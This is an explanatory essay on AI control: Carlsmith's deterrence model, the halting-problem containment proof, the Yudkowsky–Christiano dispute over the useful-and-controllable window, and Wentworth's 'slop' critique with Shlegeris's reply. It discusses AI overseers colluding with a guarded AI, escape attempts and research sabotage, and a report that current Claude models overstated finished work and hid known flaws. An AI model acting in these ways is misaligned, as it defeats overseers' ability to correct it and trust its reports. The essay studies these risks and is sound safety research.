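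AIs that help people contain a more capable AI have to be trustworthy. If they might be scheming, they might collude with the AI they are meant to guard. People can discourage this by, for example, planting fake harmful outputs and making sure that the AI overseers report them. Against a superintelligence, though, people would have to recognize and block superhuman strategies for collusion, which is the problem they wanted help with. Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted help here "an extremely dicey game" and would not be surprised if it failed.

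He concludes that restricting an AI's options suits early systems that fall short of superintelligence. Those systems can work on alignment, and developers can use the results to make the next generation more trustworthy. He wants developers to rely on restriction only temporarily, and thinks they need a mature science of shaping AIs' motives by the time they build full superintelligences. He thinks this is close to Redwood's strategy as of early 2024.

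Even for the weaker systems, the problem of superhuman strategies as he framed it goes away only if people can detect every strategy open to the AI. But AIs' abilities are likely to be uneven, so an AI that is unimpressive in most respects might still be able to do something that people cannot detect. Redwood's worry about an accidental dangerous skill is the same, though the argument for it is different.

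### The value of safeguards that eventually fail

Improving safeguards raises the level of capability at which they fail, so it helps even if every set of safeguards fails against a capable enough AI. If a company's present safeguards would contain AIs up to some level A, and better ones would contain AIs up to a higher level B, then the better ones would stop scheming AIs between A and B that would otherwise have escaped. The value of this gain depends on how long developers spend between the two levels and on what they do with the time.

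Carlsmith extends the point to superintelligence itself. He writes that success in restricting an AI's options "isn't all or nothing", because a safeguard that an AI could beat may still change whether it tries. In his framework, an AI turns on its keepers when the best way of doing so looks better to it than the best alternative. He gives no formula, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let s be the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, and let G, F and C be the value it places on succeeding, on failing and on cooperating. If it maximizes expected value, it makes the attempt when

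s × G + (1 − s) × F > C.

With G at 100, F at 0 and C at 20, the AI needs a better than 20% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. Safeguards that cut its chance from 50% to 10% would then deter it, even though they couldn't stop every attempt. If the AI gets almost nothing from cooperating, so that C is 1, the same safeguards would not deter it. This is partly why Carlsmith also wants developers to offer AIs something for cooperating. Here too, he is most hopeful about weaker AIs, because a dominant superintelligence could take the reward without cooperating.

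Carlsmith adds that a superintelligence's exact level of skill would still matter. It might be far better than any human at hacking, but its keepers would also defend themselves with AIs that are better than any human, and the outcome would depend on the gap in skill between it and them.

In a 2025 reply to John Wentworth's essay *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris wrote that control techniques probably reduce risk even when developers apply them to models that are "moderately superintelligent". This goes somewhat further than the 2024 argument, which was about AIs of roughly human ability. He acknowledged that the claim might be vague, and he offered neither a number nor a definition. He did not claim that control would make such a model safe.

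The longer people rely on partial safeguards, the more likely an AI is to escape at some point. Carlsmith quotes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, on the prospects for boxing a superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out." If the chance of an escape is 1% each month, the chance of at least one in five years is about 45%. Safeguards that cut the monthly risk to 0.1% would lower the five-year figure to about 6%. So Bostrom can be right about the long run while better safeguards still greatly reduce the risk in the years when people need them. The calculation also assumes that the AI is free to try again after a failed attempt, whereas Redwood expects a failed attempt to get the AI caught.

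### The proof that superintelligence cannot be contained

One line of argument would make talk of degrees beside the point, because it purports to prove that containment is mathematically impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, derive this from the halting problem, the task of working out whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this correctly for every program and every input. The derivation is short:

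1. Suppose there were a checker, Harm(R, D), that always finished and always answered correctly whether a program R, given the input D, will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T stops on I.
4. The checker could therefore settle whether T stops on I, simply by examining HaltHarm. Since this would work for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. So the checker cannot exist.

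To extend this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program a computer can run, that the state of the world can supply any input, and that the machine can do harm. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the impossible checker, so they conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem in general.

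The proof is valid, but it has very little to do with intelligence. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, memory permitting, and no general method can sort harmful laptop programs from harmless ones either. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use smartphones every day, confident for all practical purposes that no app will start a nuclear war, even though they have no formal guarantee. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory "cannot answer this question". The proof therefore cannot explain why a smarter AI should be harder to contain than a less intelligent one, as pessimists believe.

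The paper's definition of containment also requires more than safety, because the control strategy must permit every harmless action as well as stop every harmful one. The theorem still allows for a keeper who prevents all harm by refusing to run anything. It also allows for one who runs a program only after finding a proof that it is harmless, and who gives up looking after an hour. This second keeper would reject many harmless programs but would never run a harmful one. In practice, nobody knows how to define harm to humans precisely enough for such a proof. But that problem is separate from the halting problem, and the paper sets it aside by assuming that someone could write a perfect set of control strategies in a programming language.

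Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) raised a more basic objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a method that works for *arbitrary* programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs as parts of itself. A person with pencil and paper could also in principle carry out any program, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

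Time limits also matter, because the difficulty with HaltHarm is that harm could come after any amount of computing. If operators plan to shut a program down after a million steps, they only need to know whether it does harm within those steps. In the proof's idealized setting, they can find out by running it for that long in isolation. For a real AI, the simulation would have to include much of the world, which is infeasible to do exactly. This is a serious practical obstacle, and CSER agrees that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and that this is a great potential source of risk. But practical obstacles are a matter of degree, and people can make them larger or smaller.

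The same distinction matters in later work. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) restates the impossibility using Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalization of Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. It concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all possible inputs. Facts about how a program is built, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, remain decidable, but the paper dismisses them, arguing that safety concerns what a system does. However, facts about construction can guarantee facts about behaviour. For example, a program with no loops or other means of repeating itself will always stop. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the impossibility for arbitrary AIs but argue that developers could assemble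 AIs from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, and should require those AIs to stop after finitely many steps. It is unclear whether anyone could build a capable AI this way.

Alfonseca and colleagues seem to have narrowed their claim over time. In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, they wrote that containment was impossible in principle. In the published version, they wrote that *total* containment was impossible, and added that approximate methods might make the error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful arbitrarily low, though never zero. Alfonseca's standard was strict. In a news report by Yuan (2021), he extended the conclusion to AIs of human-level intelligence by asking, "Is it possible to control a human being in all circumstances?" It isn't, but prisons and banks function without such control, and Redwood has never promised zero risk either.

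Pessimists can still argue that this small error rate is dangerous. A checker that is wrong about one program in a million is very reassuring if the programs arrive at random, but a scheming AI would look for actions that the checker gets wrong, and it might need only one. The danger depends on how good a particular AI is at finding the errors in a particular set of safeguards, and on whether the people running it notice it looking.

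## The dispute over how long AI stays both useful and controllable

Safeguards that eventually fail are worth having only if developers make good use of the time before they fail. Redwood expects a period in which people can still control AIs that are capable enough to make later AIs much less dangerous. Yudkowsky expects no such period, because he thinks an AI weak enough to contain would be too weak to save anyone. The period could also come but last only a few months.

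The time developers spend in the range of capability where AI is both useful and controllable depends on their pace as well as the range's width. They could cross a wide range in months if they race each other, or stay in a narrow one for years if they agree to stop.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks the range is empty

Yudkowsky set out his case in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as broadly competent as a human, will kill everyone. The list predates Redwood's control program and is mostly about alignment, but several items bear on whether an AI that people can contain could also be useful.

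He argues that the leading AI developer faces a deadline, because the chips that AI runs on are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. He estimates that two years after the leader is able to destroy the world, five other developers will be able to do it too. Even if all the powerful developers held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. A cautious leader therefore gains little by building something harmless. He remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

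The leader has to use its AI for what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a single very large act that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the specialized chips, which he doesn't recommend but offers as a slight overestimate of how much power such an act would take. He argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that would stop every other developer but that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. The other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the leader, so the AI would have to do things its builders could not work out for themselves.

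*AGI Ruin* also argues that humans cannot check any AI output powerful enough to save the world. A plan that people couldn't have made relies on facts they don't know, and its effects play out in a world they only partly understand. Yudkowsky argues that people could foresee all the effects of an AI's plan only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that domain. They couldn't do so even for a plan from a human as smart as themselves who was trying to fool them.

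Yudkowsky accepts that boxing could work on "relatively weak AGIs", but argues that those AGIs could not perform a pivotal act. He and Soares make the same objection in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they describe an AI buried in concrete as safe but useless.

Yudkowsky's claim about weak acts undermines the control program less than it first appears to. It concerns AIs that are safe because they are weak, and Redwood agrees that such AIs would not be useful enough. Redwood wants to use AIs that would be very dangerous without safeguards. To show that this plan is hopeless, Yudkowsky needs his other claim, that people cannot check the work of an AI strong enough to help.

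Yudkowsky also thinks AI could become dangerous at a relatively low level of ability. In September 2021 he told Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, that an AI able to improve itself all the way to superintelligence might not be very far above human level, and could even be below it. He thought the mathematician John von Neumann could very likely do this if he could run some of his thinking at high speed, read his own source code and try out altered copies of himself. Yudkowsky was confident that AIs well above von Neumann's level could do it, and said he was less sure the further below that level an AI was.

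This is uncomfortably close to the level of AI that Redwood wants to use. But the von Neumann in this example has his own source code and permission to experiment on himself, and an AI's keepers can try to withhold both. However, a company that uses its AIs for AI research gives them much of this access, since they would read and edit the code of their successors. Limiting the AIs to safety research would reduce this risk, although the two kinds of research overlap.

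### Whether anyone needs a pivotal act

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. In his view, AIs could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is a risk. They could also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. None of these contributions has to be decisive. (Christiano was writing about aligned AIs here, so Redwood needs the further premise that AIs under control could do similar work.)

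Many partial measures could together be enough. If ten measures each remove 20% of the remaining risk, 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original risk is left. Yudkowsky could answer that the measures would not combine like this, because one reckless developer who ignored all ten could still destroy the world. The calculation therefore works for measures that protect everyone whatever that developer does, such as repairing security flaws, but much less well for measures that need the developer's cooperation, such as publishing better alignment techniques.

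Christiano also thinks many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts make poor political sense. They require an AI company to gain overwhelming power and then use it for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting access to powerful computers. A company with that much power could impose any policy it liked, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond. He thinks ordinary policy influence would need unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a better chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving at all.

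These disagreements affect how capable an AI must be to count as useful. Redwood counts an AI as useful if it can substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, which is far less than ending the risk by itself. If Yudkowsky is right about what the world needs, an AI could be both controllable and useful by Redwood's standard, and humanity could still lose.

### Whether more labour can replace deeper insight

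Yudkowsky argues that if people can't solve the problem now, they will need a mind that can do things they could not figure out. But they might only need more time. *AGI Ruin* says that none of its difficulties is impossible in principle, and Yudkowsky thinks people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Many fast AIs at roughly human level might do much of that century's work in a few years, without any of them having an idea that a human could not have had.

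Christiano similarly expects AIs to transform the world well before they need a superhuman understanding of most of it, because they have huge advantages in speed and cost. His original post also claimed that they would have made human contributions to alignment obsolete by that stage. After a commenter objected that this was a very high bar, Christiano agreed that he had been wrong and retracted the claim, though he still thought the AIs' contribution might be large compared with what humans had done. The retraction matters here because even if an AI does much of the research, some of it will still have to wait for people.

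Yudkowsky thinks people face a time limit and must also get alignment right on the first critical try, and that either constraint alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. Extra labour from fast AIs would help with the time limit, but it would not let anyone try again after a superintelligence had killed everyone.

Christiano agrees about the first critical try, but he argues that people can learn useful things beforehand by building small models of alignment failures and studying deception in weaker AIs. Control would help because if an AI tries to get past its safeguards and fails, people survive to study what it did. It is uncertain how well those lessons would apply to a much more capable AI, and *AGI Ruin* warns that problems suppressed at one level of capability may return at the next.

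### Whether people could check the work

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. He says that in almost every field of practical research, checking a result is much easier than producing it. For example, an engineer can test an engine she could not have designed.

This experience comes mostly from colleagues who wanted their work to succeed. A scheming AI might deliberately add a flaw that the usual tests would miss. Christiano recognizes this danger, and a footnote to his reply lists difficulties that he thinks deserve at least as much attention as Yudkowsky's. One is that an AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that humans would not notice even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time. Another is that some harmful actions have no recognizable consequences for many years.

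But Yudkowsky imagines people working out *all* the effects of a plan before anyone carries it out, which is more than control needs. Under control, people need to make sure that the plan does not end in catastrophe, and they can refuse to carry it out. Redwood suggests that a company could avoid using its most powerful AIs in domains where checking is hard. The company would then lose their help on that work, so the range is useful only if enough of the valuable research falls in domains that people can check.

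Christiano also doubts that AIs will be able to manipulate their checkers by the time they are valuable researchers. An AI with a human-like mix of abilities might become superhuman at research and persuasion at about the same time, and either could come first. But developers will train AIs mainly for research and give them tools designed for it. Many AIs will also work on a research problem together, whereas in a debate a single AI may be trying to manipulate a judge. If anything, he very weakly expects AIs to be relatively better at research than at persuasion, because human minds did not develop to do research.

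### How quickly AIs might cross the range

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree more about speed than their tone suggests. Christiano doesn't expect a strong technological hurdle right around human level, or much time between weak AIs and very strong ones. He thinks that once AI has a large impact, the world is more likely to become unrecognizable in years than in decades, with a real chance that it will take months.

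Unlike Yudkowsky, he expects this change to be gradual at each step. He argues that AIs will improve AI by doing research much as humans do, so there is no special moment when an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". By the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Training also favours AIs that do impressive things, so he expects an AI that can build advanced nanotechnology to come after AIs that did something slightly less impressive. If he is right, developers will get useful work out of AIs before they reach the level Yudkowsky fears.

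Yudkowsky had described AI progress to Tallinn as a series of stages rather than one sudden leap. Tallinn suggested the names "the edge" and "the fall" for two of them, and Yudkowsky added a "slide" that could come first. On the slide, AIs improve quickly because developers give them more computing power or train them for longer. Beyond the edge, an AI can improve itself all the way to superintelligence. Yudkowsky considered the fall close to certain once an AI had gone far enough, but did not claim to know how fast the slide would be. If the slide took AIs straight past the edge, developers could have almost no time to use AIs that were both useful and controllable.

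The examples on each side don't settle the question. *AGI Ruin* points to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, which shows that human ability is not an upper limit. But a Go program can play an enormous number of games and learn each result immediately, while a research project may take months to show whether an idea was any good. Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution, in which advanced technology appeared very quickly compared with the pace of natural selection. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky applies this analogy badly, because developers can deliberately shape training as it proceeds, more as animal breeders do.

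Progress that is gradual up to human level also might not stay gradual beyond it. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an essay written for LessWrong's review of posts from 2022, describes AI improving steadily and predictably, then jumping to superintelligence. The commenter thought the main difficulty would be stopping at an AI that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people, and the earlier steady progress would not make stopping there easier.

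The effect of AI doing AI research can be large even if nothing jumps. Suppose that some measure of ability has to double k times between the first transformatively useful AI and the first uncontrollable one, and that the first doubling takes d months. At a steady pace, the whole range takes k × d months. If AIs speed up the research so that each doubling takes only a fraction r of the time of the one before, it takes

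d × (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r).

If four doublings separate useful AI from uncontrollable AI and the first takes six months, a steady pace gives developers two years. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before (r = 0.7), they have about 15 months, and if r is 0.5, about 11. These values are only illustrations, and r could be above 1 if each advance were harder than the last. A past doubling time is therefore not enough to predict how long the useful period will last. People would also need to know whether the pace will hold and how many doublings the period contains, and the number of doublings is especially hard to measure in advance.

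### Safety research and capabilities research speed up together

Christiano's observation that AIs would accelerate alignment research is only partly reassuring, because they would also accelerate the work that leads to uncontrollable AI. He acknowledges that the acceleration doesn't make the problem go away.

Suppose that, without AI help, developers need 30 years to solve the safety problem and 40 years to build an uncontrollable AI. They finish the safety work with ten years to spare. If AIs make both kinds of research 30 times faster, the safety work takes 12 months, the uncontrollable AI takes 16, and the margin shrinks to four months. If people need three months at the start to set up safeguards, only one month remains. At 3,000 times the speed, the uncontrollable AI arrives in about five days, long before the safeguards are ready.

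Faster research on both safety and capabilities keeps the two results in the same order only if nothing else takes time. Anything humans have to do at their own pace, such as installing safeguards, agreeing on rules or investigating a suspicious action, takes up a larger share of the shrinking time between those results. A developer that wants to benefit from its AIs has to use them much more for safety than for capabilities.

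### What a thousandfold faster AI would save

Redwood uses the same kind of human delay to argue that developers don't need AIs much more powerful than the first transformatively useful ones. In its example, a company needs three months to set up its control scheme and other safety measures. It then has to do what would otherwise have been 30 years of research, enough to make all earlier human work on the problem obsolete. With setup time s, research time Y and a speedup of x, the total is

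s + Y / x.

If a company needs three months of setup and 30 years of research, an AI that speeds up research 30 times lets it finish in 15 months. An AI that speeds up research 3,000 times does the research in under four days, but the company still needs the three months of setup. Redwood concludes that a more powerful AI can save only so much time and might be much more dangerous.

Setup time does limit the saving, but it accounts for only three of the original 15 months, and the total in this example still falls by nearly a year, or about four fifths. Raising the speedup from 30 to 300 saves nearly 11 months, while raising it from 300 to 3,000 saves about one more. Redwood's numbers therefore support its warning against wildly superhuman AI better than they support stopping at a speedup of 30.

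Whether a year matters depends on how far behind the rivals are. Rearranging the formula gives the speedup a company needs in order to finish within a lead of L, which is Y / (L − s). With Redwood's figures for research and setup, the results are:

| Lead over dangerous rivals | Time left after setup | Speedup needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 120 times |
| 1 year | 9 months | 40 times |
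| 2 years | 21 months | about 17 times |
| 3 years | 33 months | about 11 times |

With a speedup of 30, a company with a two-year lead finishes nine months early, while one with a one-year lead finishes three months late. A lead of three months or less is useless at any speed unless the company completes the setup before its AIs become transformatively useful. Preparing early is therefore one of the easiest ways to gain time, and it requires no additional capability.

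The 30 years of research is only an illustrative assumption. If the work would take people a century, an AI that made it 30 times faster would need 40 months, and the company would miss even a three-year deadline. Making a whole research program 30 times faster is also hard. If a twentieth of the work still goes at its old pace because people have to wait for experiments or decisions, no AI can make the whole program more than 20 times faster. This counts against hopes for a quick finish with moderately capable AIs, and even more against expecting a speedup of 3,000 from very powerful ones.

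### How long a lead developers could have

In January 2024, Redwood thought that, by default, other developers would likely create a large risk one to three years after a small number of leading developers reached transformatively useful AI. Yudkowsky's figure of two years for five more developers to catch up is in the middle of that range, though he also talks of rivals only six months behind. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the length of the lead and disagree mainly about what anyone could achieve during it.

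Redwood's estimate is for the gap between the leading *group* and everyone else. The leaders could be only months apart, and each might rush for fear of the others. If they develop capabilities as fast as they can, Redwood thinks the time between useful, controllable AI and the first uncontrollable AI is reasonably likely to be too short, perhaps six months or a year. The longer period requires all the leaders to control their AIs and hold off on building uncontrollable ones.

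Redwood has some hope that AI development would pause before AIs become too powerful to control. Because control is easier to test than alignment, "stop before you can no longer control it" is a somewhat clearer line than some other standards and might be easier for governments to enforce. If political pressure is the main reason for building more powerful AIs, and no rival is about to create a real danger, advocates could use their influence to get more spending on control and a few years of delay. Redwood thinks delay is only somewhat harder to obtain than money or computing power.

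The AIs could also help extend the lead by making risks easier to demonstrate, helping governments enforce rules and designing better ways to track computing power. Tracking would do less to slow rivals who progressed mainly by improving algorithms on computers they already owned. This is why Yudkowsky insists that a lasting halt would have to cover software as well as hardware.

Redwood thinks that if this worked, people could wait decades before building wildly superintelligent AI, while less powerful AIs solved many other problems. Christiano is far more hopeful than Yudkowsky about what AIs could do in the meantime, but even he considers such restraint a difficult policy problem. He writes in his reply that it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and countries had much less to gain by breaking the agreement.

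## The objection that containment targets the wrong risk

Some pessimists accept most of Redwood's claims about containment, including that a careful company could probably stop an AI of roughly human ability from escaping. They still expect a stronger AI to cause a disaster later. Their main concern about the first very useful AIs is whether those AIs will do the research needed to make their successors safe, and containment can't fix that research if it is bad.

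John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made this case in January 2025 in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, his doesn't require the AI to be smarter than its guards. The AI in Wentworth's scenario never looks for a way to escape, so his argument doesn't depend on whether an AI could find strategies its guards didn't foresee.

### Slop instead of scheming

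Wentworth begins with a deliberately simplified two-stage model. Developers first have an early transformative AI of roughly human ability, and later a superintelligence. The superintelligence will very probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless people have already solved some hard technical problems, which nobody currently knows how to solve. As Wentworth understands it, the hope behind control is that the early AI will help solve these problems. The main danger at the first stage is then that the early AI doesn't solve them but people believe it has.

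He calls this kind of bad research "slop". It looks right to its readers but is wrong, even though the AI doesn't intend to deceive them. In the story he considers most typical, a company's alignment team asks the early AI how to align a superintelligence, and the answer looks fine at first glance. The team can't test it on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and all its experience is with weaker AIs. The team approves the plan, the company speeds up its AI's self-improvement, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

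In one variant of the story, a sycophantic AI, one that tells people what they want to hear, supplies clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. If the team asks the AI to criticize its own proposal, the criticism may sound thorough but miss the fatal flaw, because satisfying these researchers is easier than solving the problem. In another variant, the team correctly establishes that the AI isn't scheming, then trusts its research too much. In others, the company's leaders never ask for the research, want it only for show, or implement a simplified version that doesn't work.

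Even fairly good reviewers can accept a lot of slop. Suppose one in five of the AI's proposals is sound, and the reviewers accept every sound proposal and reject 80% of the others. Out of 100 proposals, they accept 20 sound ones and 16 unsound ones, so 44% of the accepted work is wrong. If only one proposal in 100 is sound, the same reviewers accept it along with about 20 unsound ones, and 95% of the accepted work is wrong. The reviewers' approval is therefore weaker evidence on problems that are harder for the AI, because fewer of its proposals are sound.

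One commenter asked whether people would notice the slop, since they would also be using their AIs on physics or biology, where they can check the results. Wentworth expects the same AIs to make real breakthroughs in those fields but produce slop in alignment. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so it favours correct answers when evaluators can check them but may favour work that plays to their biases when they can't. People could then infer little about the quality of an AI's alignment research from its record in mathematics.

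Another commenter thought an AI at least as good as him at alignment research would recognize when it was writing slop. Wentworth replied that a model trained to predict text can reproduce the work of mediocre researchers without considering what better ones would have written. Even if an AI could recognize these failures, it would need some reason to prevent them, and he doesn't think training provides one.

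There will probably be more than two stages of development, but Wentworth argues that this doesn't remove the problem. The last AI before superintelligence has to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The AI before that has to get its successor to actually solve it, and so on back to the first AI and its human overseers. Optimists expect the intermediate stages to help, because each AI then only has to align one slightly more capable than itself. Suppose a single leap to superintelligence would succeed 30% of the time. Five smaller steps would improve on that only if each succeeded more than about 79% of the time. Small steps might well be that reliable, but this calculation assumes the steps are independent. If overseers accept slop at the first step, the later AIs will build on it.

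Wentworth also doubts that what people learn by controlling early AIs will carry over to later ones. Developers might reach more powerful AI by letting models reason at far greater length, until the reasoning resembles the written record of a simulated society. No one could read much of it, and spot checks wouldn't help much because the meaning of each passage would depend on its context. Some part of the society would probably be discussing deception even if the system as a whole was harmless. Reassuring passages would also prove little, just as people at a charity may talk constantly about reducing poverty while the charity's effects are different.

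Wentworth hears many researchers put the chance of doom at 2% to 20% because they think an early AI is that likely to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for successful scheming by early AI, but he thinks most of the total risk lies elsewhere.

### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations. He didn't think it showed that control should get less than, say, 20% of all research effort on AI safety. It seemed robustly good to him to stop early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research, and he felt that sceptics had some burden to show why people could ignore the problem. He had not published a detailed estimate of how much this work mattered. That would require forecasting complicated events, such as whether an escaped AI would push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence they would otherwise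 have held off on.

Shlegeris also counted getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control. Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes, because that was technically simpler, and it hoped to do more on research sabotage. He also favoured work on getting good research out of AIs that *aren't* scheming, but he didn't consider that a control problem. This concedes a good deal to Wentworth, whose typical disaster involves an AI that isn't scheming. Shlegeris's defence is that control was never presented as a complete plan. He pointed to Redwood's 2024 essay, which says that wildly superintelligent AI can't be made safe without alignment or some other method that looks beyond the AI's outward behaviour.

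About eight months later, Wentworth explained why he had not answered. He thought Shlegeris had accepted the limitations and replied only that scheming seemed intuitively important. Wentworth expected scheming in early AIs to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expected the opposite. They had identified this as their central disagreement but had not debated it, and Wentworth was content with that.

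Elsewhere in the discussion, Shlegeris said that Wentworth's position seemed to require that huge numbers of scheming AIs, each as capable as John von Neumann, wouldn't matter, which he found crazy. Wentworth answered with several ways the situation might not arise. The critical AIs might come before there were huge numbers at that level. Just reading their written reasoning might still be enough to catch them. They might not scheme by default, or their schemes might fail because they didn't fully cooperate, or the future might be too strange for the picture to apply. He thought these possibilities together were far more probable than the standard story about scheming.

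Shlegeris replied that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AIs are also scheming. Wentworth answered that the AIs probably wouldn't scheme enough, or competently enough, for scheming to be the main obstacle. If both problems stayed as severe as they were in the AIs of early 2025, slop would be by far the greater barrier to using AIs for alignment.

They also disagreed about a safeguard. Suppose an AI answers questions that would each take a person eight hours, and its overseers fear that it will occasionally lie. Shlegeris suggested asking the AI for its reasoning and comparing its answers to different versions of each question, since consistent lies are hard to construct. Wentworth thought this would miss the errors that matter. If most human experts believe the same wrong answer and training has rewarded the AI for agreeing with experts, it will give that answer every time.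 Overseers who share the mistake could then miss it, even if the check exposes lies.

Some commenters objected to Wentworth's list of disasters. One argued that several were failures of leadership, which no technical research could fix, and that the others would defeat every kind of safety research, so the list gave no reason to single out control. Wentworth replied that deep understanding also makes leaders and regulators more competent, as it has in electrical engineering. He agreed that other branches of safety research had some of the same problems, but left them for another discussion.

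A reader who returned to the essay a year later called it the clearest account of the slop path he knew, but thought it neglected a hope Christiano had also raised. The hope was that AIs short of superintelligence could produce convincing evidence of danger and so make developers more cautious. Control would help a little with this, and people would presumably find it easier to be cautious if they weren't also dealing with an escaped AI.

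### A toy model of the two risks

Wentworth gave no figures for his two stages, so a commenter made some up. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe from early AI and *b* the risk from later AI for those who survive the first stage. The chance of surviving both is

(1 − a) × (1 − b).

The commenter set early risk at 10% and later risk at 99%, which makes the chance of survival 0.9%. He then supposed that an extra billion dollars spent on control would halve the early risk to 5%, and that the same money spent on alignment would cut the later risk to 98%. Spending on control would raise the chance of survival to 0.95%, while spending on alignment would raise it to 1.8%, a gain 18 times as large.

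He nevertheless took the model as an argument for funding control. Across eight billion people, a gain of 0.05 percentage points amounts to four million expected lives, at about $250 each. By that estimate, both kinds of research are extremely cost-effective. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks control is worthless, but a weaker one to Wentworth if skilled researchers are the scarce resource, because a person working on the less cost-effective kind is not working on the other.

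The ranking depends heavily on the assumed figures. The commenter assumed that both fields are equally neglected and tractable, so that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving either stage. Under that assumption, money always does more good at the more dangerous stage. Other assumptions give other rankings:

| Assumed effect of the extra spending | Survival with no extra spending | With the money on control | With the money on alignment |
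|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's figures | 0.90% | 0.95% | 1.80% |
| Alignment is harder to improve: later risk falls only from 99% to 98.95% | 0.90% | 0.95% | 0.945% |
| Later risk is lower and hard to improve: it falls from 50% to 49% | 45% | 47.5% | 45.9% |
| Control also protects alignment research, so either kind of spending cuts later risk from 99% to 98% | 0.90% | 1.90% | 1.80% |

The last row best represents Shlegeris's argument. If scheming AIs would sabotage research on their successors, preventing the sabotage also lowers the later risk, and control can be the better option even on very pessimistic assumptions. If the research would have been slop anyway, this benefit mostly disappears.

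Without such a benefit, control can multiply the chance of survival in the model by at most 1 / (1 − a), by removing the early risk completely. For the early risks of 2% to 20% that Wentworth accepts, that is a factor of 1.02 to 1.25. So the case for making control a priority depends on either the later risk being moderate or control improving the later work.

### Slop in current AIs

Redwood has moved closer to Wentworth's diagnosis since then. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt wrote that, in his experience, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work on hard tasks, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. The problem was worst on tasks whose results a program couldn't easily check. Greenblatt felt that AIs' ability to make work look good was improving faster than their ability to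 do good work.

For example, he asked an AI to build a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning. In the first version, the questions themselves gave away the answer to an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neat sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately identified the flaw.

His best guess is that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed at tasks that are hard to grade, and that the habit carried over into use. He doesn't think they were deliberately sabotaging his work, but their behavior is somewhat worse than an honest mistake, since an AI that spots the flaw when asked could have mentioned it earlier. In a 2026 comment, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, distinguished between AIs that don't try very hard to do good research and AIs that try hard but make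 innocent mistakes. Dai suspects that the innocent mistakes could be more dangerous, because people already notice poor effort on everyday tasks. If developers got AIs to try harder, the AIs would seem aligned while still offering flawed solutions that looked good both to people and to the AIs themselves.

Greenblatt's account is one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and he was pushing them near their limits. He expected improvement too. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks equally demanding for the models of the time. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking is about as hard as doing the work. Much of alignment research is like that. (Later studies of AIs doing research test the point more systematically.)

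Having a second AI review the work helped, but the first AI's write-ups sometimes misled the reviewer. Greenblatt resolved roughly 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another using instructions he had tailored to it himself.

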